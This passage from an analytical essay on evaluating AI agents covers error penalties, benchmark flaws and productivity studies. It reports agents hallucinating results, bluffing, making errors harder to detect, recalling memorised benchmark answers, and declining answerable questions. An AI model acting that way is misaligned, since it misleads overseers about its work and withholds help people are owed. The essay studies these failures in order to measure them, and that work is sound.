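| OpenAI | 94.8% | 3.3% | 22% | 0.925 | 0.862 | 0.757 |
| Gemini | 96.8% | 0.2% | 98% | 0.916 | 0.793 | 0.588 |
| CustomGPT.ai | 86.6% | 11.1% | 17% | 0.840 | 0.767 | 0.645 |

Gemini is the most accurate, but it comes second at k = 4 and last at k = 9. This drop depends on the rule about missing answers. Gemini gave 53 answers to the questions covered by this rule, and 33 of them were true. If those 33 had counted as right, Gemini would have led at k = 1 and stayed ahead of CustomGPT.ai at k = 9, by about 0.70 to 0.67.

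Whether the rule is fair depends on what the customer is paying for. A true answer from outside the documents is a corrupt success, like the refund made without checking the ticket. The model would seldom know what a firm's private documents say from other sources, so answering from outside them could produce many more false answers. This seems likely to Do Rosario and colleagues, but they didn't test it. All three work for CustomGPT.ai, whose system doesn't come first at any penalty they tried.

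Some rubrics for longer answers also subtract points. In *Beyond Fluency* (Al-Sumaidaee, Abdoli and colleagues, 2026), native speakers scored models' explanations of Saudi expressions. A model earned points for each element of the right explanation and lost points for each error, so its score on a question could fall below zero. The researchers allowed this because a wrong answer padded with fabrications misleads the reader, which is worse than being unhelpful. All four models had at least one negative score.

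*AgenticFinBench* (2026) combines a rubric with an audit of individual claims. It covers 230 tasks based on requests that people had made to financial agents, such as analyzing a company or planning an investment, and compares 18 agent systems. An AI judge first scores each answer out of 100 on a rubric written for that task, which has its own deductions for foreseeable mistakes. The audit then has three steps:

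1. A model splits the answer into separate factual claims.
2. Another model checks whether the log of the agent's work supports each claim.
3. It looks for outside evidence where the log is inconclusive. A claim counts as a hallucination if the log doesn't support it and the evidence contradicts it.

In one case, an agent reported that a company's shares had risen 16.6% since January, although the prices it had retrieved implied a fall of about 17%. A minor factual error subtracts 3 points, and one that weakens a substantive point subtracts 12. An error that reverses the main conclusion or breaks a key calculation subtracts 25 and also caps the task's score at 60. Several false claims with the same cause count as one error.

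The audit changed which system ranked first. On the rubric alone, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, running in the Pi harness, came first with about 95 points. It lost 7.58 points in the audit and fell to fourth, with 87.84. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's Codex, lost only 0.27 points and rose from fifth to first, with 89.20. The two final scores are close enough that their order could be due to chance, but the audit found at least one hallucination in 41.7% of the DeepSeek system's answers, compared with 3.0% of the GPT system's.

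Hallucination rates are much lower per claim than per answer. Across the 18 systems, 0.03% to 2.38% of claims were hallucinations, but 0.9% to 47.0% of answers contained at least one. A firm that accepts or rejects whole reports needs the rate per answer.

However, the score for a task can't fall below zero. An agent that declined would satisfy little or nothing in the rubric and also score about zero, so an agent has nothing to lose by bluffing. The benchmark can therefore distinguish careful agents from careless ones when they attempt every task, but it gives them no reason to abstain.

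### Choosing k

Any single penalty is somewhat arbitrary. Kalai and colleagues (2025) accept that matching penalties to real harm would be impractical, because harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. But leaving out penalties also sets a value for k, which is zero, and very few firms would say that a wrong result is no worse for them than an abstention.

Ravikumar recommends publishing scores over a range of penalties, so that readers can find the ranking that fits how much harm a wrong answer would do them. One range of penalties is enough for any scheme that assigns fixed values to right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, because each such scheme reduces to a single confidence threshold. He tested this on published SimpleQA results for eight models from 2024. When the penalty rose from k = 1 to k = 2, OpenAI's o1-preview fell from first to fifth, and Claude 3 Sonnet,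 which answered only a quarter of the questions, rose from fourth to first.

A vendor could still publish only the part of the range in which its product leads, so evaluators should choose the range before they see the results. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* shows net benefit for thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95 but draws conclusions only from 0.05 to 0.30, a range chosen in advance. At 0.05, a missed cancer counts 19 times as much as an unnecessary referral, and at 0.30 it counts 2.3 times as much. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, advise that doctors can adopt a test if it gives the most benefit across a range of reasonable preferences. If two agents' scores cross within the range, a firm has to work out its own k.

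Recalculating old results doesn't show what an agent would have done if it had known the penalty. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in each question. When they did this with GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, the models declined more often as the penalty rose, but not often enough. Without the two-answer check, all four scored below zero at k = 3 and k = 9, which is worse than if they had declined every question. It makes sense to test agents both with and without a stated penalty, since real users rarely state one.

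### Too much refusal

A harsh penalty can make a useful agent score below one that does nothing. At k = 9, an agent that gets 85 tasks right and 15 wrong scores −50. None of Ravikumar's eight models reached zero at k = 1 or k = 2. If errors do that much harm, the score is correct and using none of those models is the right decision. The danger is applying a penalty that suits medical advice to work where errors do little harm.

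Training can make this mistake permanent. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes that training with one fixed penalty builds in one attitude to risk. An agent trained this way would be as cautious with a playlist as with a company's accounts. An earlier method stated the required confidence in the prompt, but its developers reported that the model failed to learn different behavior for different targets. The 2026 paper proposes a new training method to fix this.

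Evaluators can check whether an agent declines too much by making it attempt the tasks it declined. The experiment with GPT-5-mini came close to this by telling the model to guess, which raised its right answers by 5.8 percentage points and its wrong answers by 55.9. If its other answers stayed about the same, fewer than one in ten of the extra answers were right, and declining was the better choice at any k above about 0.1. CustomGPT.ai's system sometimes declined when it could have answered. In a third of its failures in pilot runs, it declined or answered wrongly even though the right answer was in the text it had retrieved.

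The overall refusal rate can also hide differences between groups of users. Ravikumar gives the example of a model that often declines medical questions in Swahili. That is appropriate if the model knows less in Swahili, but not if it declines more often on questions it could answer as well in Swahili as in other languages. He recommends reporting refusals and accuracy for each group on questions of similar difficulty.

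### What an average leaves out

A fixed k gives every wrong result the same penalty. Suppose four of agent B's five errors are misspelled labels, with a penalty of 1 each, and the fifth is deleting a customer's records, with a penalty of 100. B's score is then 60 − 4 − 100 = −44, instead of 40 at k = 4.

Penalties that vary with severity help, but an average can still hide a rare, severe failure. In the Saudi test, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.7 had similar average scores (52.6% and 50.7%). GPT-5.6 had the highest median of the four models (61.5%) but also the worst single result (−44.8%). Gemini's worst result was −6.2%. A firm that could absorb small errors but not a serious one might reasonably prefer Gemini.

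Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues report each model's lowest score and its number of negative scores alongside the average, which takes little extra work. Every extra test is another chance to fail badly, so the lowest score is comparable only between agents that did the same tests. The average of the worst 5% of runs is steadier. Neither measure can include a disaster too rare to occur in the test.

### Mistakes by the graders

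A benchmark that misses silent errors will overstate a penalty score by more than it overstates accuracy. If a grader marks a wrong result as right, the agent gains a point it should not have and avoids losing k points, so the score is too high by k + 1. Suppose a stricter check finds that 6 of agent B's 60 "right" results are wrong. Its accuracy falls from 60% to 54%, but its score at k = 4 falls from 40 to 10.

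Simple faults in the grading software can do as much damage. Before their main test, Do Rosario and colleagues found that the program that recognized abstentions was failing without warning, and that its fallback would have marked every abstention as a wrong answer. For CustomGPT.ai, which declined 11.1% of the questions, this would have cut the score at k = 4 by about 0.44, more than half the total.

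Their graders only had to compare short answers with known ones, and three AI judges all agreed 98.9% of the time. Judging whether a financial analysis contains a particular serious mistake is harder. On the items in *AgenticFinBench* that subtract points, the AI judge agreed with the experts' final verdict 85% of the time, about as often as two experts agreed with each other.

Rough levels of severity still seem better than none. The researchers showed experts pairs of answers that the rubric alone ranked one way and the audit ranked the other. The experts agreed with the audit in 66% of pairs and with the rubric in 20%. A flat penalty of 8 points for each hallucination agreed with the experts in only 55%. But the experts were only comparing answers, and no client acted on the advice or lost money. A firm that keeps a ledger of its accepted work can replace such opinions with recorded losses,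 at least for the kinds of error it has already seen.

### Errors that the penalty doesn't reach

A penalty applies only to errors that somebody finds. If an undetected wrong result scores as a right one, and d is the chance of detection, a wrong result scores on average

(1 − d) − kd = 1 − (k + 1)d

At k = 4, the expected score for a wrong submission is −1.5 when the grader finds half the errors and zero when it finds a fifth of them. If the grader finds fewer than a fifth, an agent gains by submitting work it knows is wrong. An agent trained on this score can improve by making fewer errors or by making its errors harder to find. Raising k strengthens both incentives because the agent then loses more points for each detected error.

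The tests with penalties provide little evidence of how agents would respond to this incentive. Do Rosario and colleagues applied their penalty afterwards to systems that had not been told about it. The audit in *AgenticFinBench* deducts points only for claims that evidence contradicts, so an agent could reduce its penalties by replacing precise statements with vague ones that nobody can check. Penalizing every claim that the agent's log doesn't support would close this gap, but it would also penalize many accurate claims. Depending on the system, between 43% and 91% of the claims such a rule would have flagged were true.

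A better remedy is to make it pay for the agent to reveal its doubts. Under confidence-based marking, which *Check The Scoreboard* also tested, the model states how sure it is of each answer:

| Stated confidence | If right | If wrong | Best choice when the chance of being right is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | +1 | 0 | Below 67% |
| Medium | +2 | −2 | 67% to 80% |
| High | +3 | −6 | Above 80% |

A coding agent could label its patches in the same way, and the firm could send the doubtful ones for closer review. The models in the test stated high confidence on the two easier question sets and lower confidence on the hardest, so their labels were somewhat informative.

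Labeling its work honestly improves an agent's score only if the firm also finds errors in the work labeled as safe. The firm should audit a random sample of that work, including some that is several months old, and correct the agent's score when it finds an error. If developers train the agent on the ordinary checks, they should keep the audit results out of training. If the agent's score on the ordinary checks then keeps rising while its audited score stays flat, it may be learning to get errors past the checks.

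## Do agent benchmarks overstate net contribution?

Most published benchmark scores subtract nothing for errors, and hardly anyone audits the accepted work months later. It is tempting to conclude that benchmarks overstate what agents contribute. That argument has five premises:

1. A benchmark counts a pass as a full success and a failure as zero.
2. Some passes are unusable or harmful.
3. Agents provide no uncounted value that makes up for this.
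4. People's work doesn't contain the same hidden harm.
5. Readers take the score for net contribution.

The conclusion follows if all five are true, but the evidence for them is uneven, and a lot depends on amounts. Suppose an agent has a score of s and produces acceptable work on a share a of the tasks. Let u be the average value of its attempts at the other tasks, as a fraction of the value of a success. Then

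net value per task = a + (1 − a)u

The score is too high whenever u is less than (s − a)/(1 − a). In the billing example, a sound patch gained $540. Relative to that gain, the patch that the reviewer rejected was worth about −0.11 successes, and the faulty patch that was merged was worth about −10 successes. One such faulty merge in 100 tasks lowers net value by ten points.

### All or nothing

SWE-bench scores each task as either a pass or a failure. Each task comes from a resolved issue in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix. Its patch must pass two sets of hidden tests, one for the requested fix and one for features that worked before. A patch that fails any test scores zero, the same as an empty file.

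SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in August 2024, contains 500 of these tasks. Three engineers had checked each one for unfair tests and vague descriptions. For the next year and a half, AI companies routinely reported scores on it when they released new models.

### Passing patches that maintainers would reject

In a March study, METR (2026) asked four maintainers of some of these projects (two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest) whether they would merge 296 AI patches for SWE-bench Verified tasks. The study covered 95 issues and five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the main analysis, the maintainers reviewed only patches that had passed the tests, and METR counted every patch that had failed them as a rejection.

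The maintainers either accepted each patch or requested changes, and METR didn't tell them who had written it. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR treated this as a measure of noise in the maintainers' decisions and divided each agent's merge rate by 0.68.

After this correction, merge rates averaged 24.2 percentage points below the automated scores (standard error 2.7). Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. The two gaps imply an average automated score of about 58% and a merge rate of about 23%, or 33% after the correction.

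The acceptance rate for human patches is a rough estimate because it comes from only 47 patches, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 54% to 80%. METR's standard error doesn't include this uncertainty. Across that range, the corrected gap stays between about 16 and 29 points. The correction also assumes that maintainers wrongly reject agents' patches as often as people's. That is hard to check, but maintainers rated the human patches 90% of the way to being mergeable on average, so many of their objections were probably about finishing touches.

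Agents' patches were rejected for reasons that varied in seriousness, from ignoring the project's style to breaking unrelated code or not fixing the issue. Claude Opus 4's merge rate was barely higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many more of its patches passed the tests and failed review only on code quality. The automated score counted these additional patches as full successes. They were worth less to a firm than merged patches, but they still had some value because clumsy code that works is easier to repair than code that doesn't.

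METR is careful about what the study shows. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would usually revise a patch after review, and METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. The maintainers came from only three of the 12 projects and couldn't run the automated checks they normally rely on. But METR also asked them to ignore missing tests, which helped the agents. The newest model tested dates from September 2025, and nobody seems to have repeated the study with 2026 models.

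The study also measures rejection at review. A rejected patch wastes the run and the reviewer's time, but it never reaches a customer. The 24 points exclude any harm from patches the maintainers accepted. In the comparison by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, agents' merged pull requests needed about 1.3 more fixes per hundred than people's. If 33 patches are merged for every 100 tasks, that is 0.43 extra faults. If each does $6,000 of harm, as the billing fault did, they subtract nearly five more points.

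### A benchmark for mergeable code

METR's maintainers judged patches that agents had written to pass tests. In June 2026, Cognition, the company that makes Devin, released FrontierCode, a benchmark that directly scores whether a project could merge the patch. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 20 maintainers wrote its 150 tasks, based on 36 projects, and spent over 40 hours on each task.

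Each task has a list of criteria, some of which are "blockers", meaning faults that would stop a maintainer from merging. The grading has two stages:

1. If the patch fails any blocker, it scores zero.
2. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the criteria that it meets, including ones for style and readability.

Some blockers are ordinary tests, and others limit which files the patch may change. The grader also runs the agent's own tests on the old code and requires them to fail, because a test that passes before the fix doesn't test the fix. The billing patch would still satisfy this check. The firm's old code didn't charge by the day at all, so the agent's tests would fail on it even though they contain the same miscount as the patch.

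In June, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a harder version on October 27, with larger tasks from more projects. Claude Opus 5.5 leads on it with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8% and Grok 4.7 with 28.6%.

These scores are far below the 80% or so that good models reach on SWE-bench Verified, but the difference doesn't measure how much SWE-bench overstates net contribution, because the tasks are different and Cognition chose hard ones. METR's comparison is a better measure because it applies two standards to the same patches.

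FrontierCode can also be too strict. One task asks for a new function, LOG_WARNING, to print every warning. Opus 4.8 repeatedly used it for only the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. The program's output is the same, but someone who later changes where LOG_WARNING sends its messages would split the warning in two. The maintainer made this a blocker, so the patch scores zero. A reviewer could fix it in a couple of minutes, and most firms would be glad to have the patch.

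The new version adds criteria for thoroughness. For example, if the task describes a bug in one part of the code and a similar part has the same bug, the agent should fix both. Such criteria may catch some faults that would otherwise become silent harm, but only faults the task's author thought of, and the score still doesn't measure what happens after the day of grading.

Cognition has an interest in FrontierCode results because it sells coding agents and trains its own models. Its *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) advertises a model partly by its FrontierCode score. The company keeps the tasks private so that models can't train on them, but this also makes the grading hard for outsiders to check. *FrontierCode 1.1*, a page by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, takes its results from Cognition's leaderboard, so it isn't an independent check. The page notes that version 1.1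 gives a zero to runs in which the agent looked up the solution online.

### Good work that scores zero

A benchmark can also reject work that is perfectly good. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks:

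| Problem | Share of the 138 tasks |
|---|---|
| Tests require details that the description doesn't mention | 35.5% |
| Tests check features that the description doesn't ask for | 18.8% |
| Other flaws | 5.1% |

In one case, the tests import a function called get_annotation, a name that appears nowhere in the description, so a correct solution that gives the function any other name fails. In another, the original developer fixed three issues at once, and the tests cover all three even though the description covers only one.

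The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked tasks that were hard for a strong model, and flawed tests can make a task hard. The flawed tasks number 82, or about 16% of the 500. If agents did sound work on all 82 and got no credit for it, their scores would be about 16 points too low, which would cancel much of the gap METR found.

METR's check suggests that the real figure is much smaller. Its maintainers reviewed patches for 27 issues that had failed the tests and found a valid patch for only one issue. The sample is small and not random, and it is compatible with a rate as high as 19%. The two results don't conflict, because a test that can wrongly reject a good patch may still have rejected mostly bad ones.

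The same audit gives a reason to think scores are too high. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or task descriptions, which means that these were in the models' training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve fairly. The tests for one of them required a parameter called edit_only that the task description didn't specify, and in its reasoning the model recalled the parameter from a later release of Django.

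OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer set of longer tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a later audit of SWE-Bench Pro, estimates that about 30% of its 731 public tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. Some tests are too strict, but others check so little that an incomplete fix can pass. Engineers chose weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, while OpenAI's AI-assisted review put the figure at 4.1%.

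The best score on SWE-Bench Pro had risen to 80.3% by then. If 30% of the tasks are broken, only 70% are sound, so at least ten points of that score must come from broken tasks. Some of those passes may be good work that happened to match an unstated requirement. Others are presumably incomplete fixes or remembered answers. Flawed tests therefore both raise and lower scores, and neither audit shows which effect is larger.

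### What a failed attempt is worth

An attempt that deserves to fail can still be useful, since it may locate the faulty file or contain most of the right code. METR's maintainers rated how close each patch was to being mergeable. If every patch at least 80% of the way there counts as a success, the uncorrected gap between tests and maintainers shrinks from 34.9 points to 23.8. So on about 11% of tasks, the agent's patch passed the tests and was nearly good enough to merge, but the maintainer rejected it.

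With a score of 58% and a merge rate of 33%, the formula gives a break-even value of 0.36 for u. This means the score would be about right if the average attempt that didn't produce a mergeable patch were still worth 36% of a success. That seems high for a firm that throws rejected patches away, since each one costs it money.

It is less far-fetched for a firm that sends the patch back with comments. At the prices in the billing example, the firm still gains $480, or 89% of the usual saving, from a patch that succeeds on the second try, and loses $120 on one that fails twice. The average reaches 36% if slightly more than half of the failures succeed on the second try. We can't tell from METR's study whether they would. Another round of review also gives the firm another chance to accept a faulty patch.

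People who use agents work with them in rounds. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026), a review of research on coding agents, describes a Microsoft study in which 19 developers used an agent on 33 real issues. They resolved about half, and did better when they worked with the agent step by step than when they gave it the whole issue at once. The review also cites SWE-chat, a collection of 6,000 real sessions with coding agents. Only 44% of the code the agents wrote ended up in a commit, and users corrected, interrupted or otherwise objected to the agent in 44% of their turns.

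The first 44% is not a success rate. A developer may throw away two drafts and keep a third that saves an afternoon. Correcting the drafts also takes time, and a benchmark with a single attempt measures neither that time nor the better result. Agents probably do provide some uncounted value, but whether it is enough to justify the score depends on how the firm uses them.

### Mistakes in the human baseline

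Benchmarks generally treat the human solution as correct. Every original patch passes SWE-bench's tests by design, so people in effect score 100%. But the project maintainers in METR's study wanted changes to about a third of the same patches.

Cognition had a similar experience with FrontierCode. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the benchmark's reference solution differs from the change that the project merged. Not every difference is a correction, but Cognition reports that its reviews often found edge cases that the original change had not handled. In one task, an AI agent auditing the benchmark found a security hole in code that the project had already merged. If an agent had written that code, it would be a good example of silent harm.

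People's work also has hidden faults, so the premise is false if it means that human work has none. But the argument only requires that agents' accepted work do more hidden harm than the human work it replaces, and the studies of corrective maintenance indicate that it probably does modestly more.

### How people read the scores

A score of 58% isn't an overstatement if readers take it to mean only that the agent passed 58% of a set of tests. METR calls reading more into the score a "naive interpretation" of the benchmark, but it didn't study how many people do this.

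Companies sometimes encourage a broader reading of benchmark scores. Lu and colleagues write that businesses can trust FrontierCode to evaluate the "production readiness" of their models. The publicity for GDPval compared the speed and price of models with those of experts but left out the cost of human oversight. A manager could easily treat such numbers as savings. It is much safer for an engineer to use the same scores to decide which two agents to try, and METR itself says that benchmarks are useful for comparing models.

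Bhati proposes counting only a "production-qualified change", which has passed every check on its way into use, such as review, security scans and deployment. That count would measure contribution more closely than a test score does. But the billing patch would almost certainly have qualified, since no check flagged it and the servers ran normally.

### Level, trend and ranking

A benchmark might get the level of performance wrong but still show correctly how fast agents are improving or which agent is best. The evidence of error is strongest for the level. In METR's study, the gap appeared in all three projects, at 18 points in scikit-learn, 23 in Sphinx and 43 in pytest. For models up to late 2025, SWE-bench Verified scores clearly overstated how often a first attempt was ready to merge. Overstating merge readiness isn't quite the same as overstating net value, for the reasons above.

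There is only weak evidence that automated scores are rising faster than merge rates. Corrected merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than automated scores, but with a standard error of 5.5, the difference isn't significant at the 5% level. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, merge rates rose faster than scores.

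The difference, even if real, is consistent with a constant share of passing patches being mergeable, so it may not mean that quality is lagging behind test performance. The share of issues with a passing patch rose from about 32% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 66% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. If 58% of passing patches were mergeable throughout, which is the corrected average, merge rates would have risen from about 18% to 38%, a gain of 20 points compared with 34 for the score. Over the 15 months between those models, the merge rate would have gained about 11 points a year less than the score, slightly more than the gap METR measured.

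More recent results don't suggest that mergeability has stalled. The best score on FrontierCode's 100 hardest tasks rose from 34.3% in June to 54.6% in October, although Cognition revised the benchmark in between. The best score on the original SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before OpenAI's audit. Flawed tests may have limited that increase, in which case the benchmark was understating the trend by then.

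Rankings can change with the standard too. METR used the patches to estimate each model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) at which it succeeds half the time:

| Model | Time horizon by automated tests | Time horizon by maintainers' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
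| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

GPT-5 ranks second when scored by the tests but ties for last when scored by the maintainers, who often objected to its code quality. The horizon estimates are rough because most SWE-bench tasks are of similar length and METR had to extrapolate to get horizons as short as two minutes. The difference between two minutes and four probably means little, but the sevenfold gap for Sonnet 4.5 is too large to dismiss as imprecision.

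Among current models, the leaders seem fairly stable, with Opus 5.5 first and GPT-6 Astra second on both FrontierCode 1.1 and 2.0. Of the eight models on both lists, Cognition's SWE-2 falls from third (50.0%) on 1.1 to sixth (23.9%) on 2.0. Its training still seems to have helped on both versions, not just the older one, since it leads Kimi K3, the model it is built on, by 5.8 points on 1.1 and 6.2 on 2.0.

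Rankings differ more between benchmarks. In the results that Cognition published for seven models in September, Claude Fable 5.1 is second on FrontierCode 1.1 and sixth on DeepSWE, another coding benchmark. None of these rankings accounts for how much damage each model's errors do, and penalizing errors can change the order again.

### Developers who work with agents

Field studies avoid some of these problems because they measure people doing their jobs. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports on METR's 2025 randomized trial, which covered 16 experienced open-source developers and 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for five years on average. The researchers randomly chose the tasks on which developers could use AI, mostly Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

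The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Instead, AI increased it by 19%, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. After the study, they still believed AI had cut their time by 20%. The best models at the time could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified tasks by themselves, so anyone who used those scores to estimate AI's net contribution would have been badly wrong about this group.

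The result is out of date. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first. Those ten took 18% less time with AI, and the new recruits took 4% less, but both confidence intervals extend to a 9% slowdown. METR believes the true savings are larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the study for that reason, and one avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder.

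Giving everyone the same task prevents developers from holding tasks back. In METR's pilot *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published on November 30, 2026, participants had eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. METR randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot doesn't show how using either model compares with working without AI.

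None of this evidence measures silent harm separately. In the developer trials, timing ends when the developer considers the task finished. The recorded time includes checking and correcting the agent's work, but not fixing faults that nobody has noticed, so those faults make the task look quicker. The fixed-task pilot leaves less room for hidden faults because its result is a running time that participants can measure immediately.

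Speed can also differ from value. In a survey in May, METR (2026) asked about the two separately, defining value as what the respondent's team or managers would find valuable. Asking about value is better, but respondents can't report harm they don't know about. The developer trials could be used to find some of this harm with little extra work. METR assigned those tasks at random, so somebody could now trace later bug fixes to them and compare the two groups without worrying that agents had received the easier work.

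### More code, fewer extra releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured output instead of time. They combined GitHub records for more than 100,000 developers with data on their use of AI tools. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier, because many apparent non-users at the time of adoption might have been using AI privately. The figures below cover developers who had adopted all three kinds of tool in the study: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

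| Measure of output | Level compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3× |
| Files changed | 3.9× |
| Commits | 2.8× |
| Pull requests | 2.5× |
| Projects worked on | 1.5× |
| Releases | 1.3× |

Commits rose by 180% but releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to work that people still do, such as reviewing code and preparing releases. Their model has an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, so extra code is a poor substitute for the human work required after it is written. If reviewers can handle only a limited number of pull requests, faster coding mostly increases the number waiting for review.

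This is strong evidence against treating the amount of code as contribution. It is weaker evidence about benchmarks, because a model's score could be accurate on every task and its work could still wait in the same queue. The 30% also comes from public projects, and the figure may be different for software that companies write for their own use.

Silent harm could make the release figure too high or too low. A faulty release counts the same as a sound one, and if the developer then publishes another release to repair it, the count goes up again. If the developer instead spends a month looking for the fault, the next release is delayed and the count goes down. The data would look the same if the developer had spent that month waiting for review.

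Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, to see whether people used the extra software. The number of new apps rose in most of them, but total use of apps in their first three months didn't rise in any, and a larger share of new apps attracted almost no users. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet. The researchers can't tell which, because they can judge quality only from things like ratings and downloads, and even an app that slowly corrupts its users' files could have excellent ratings for months.
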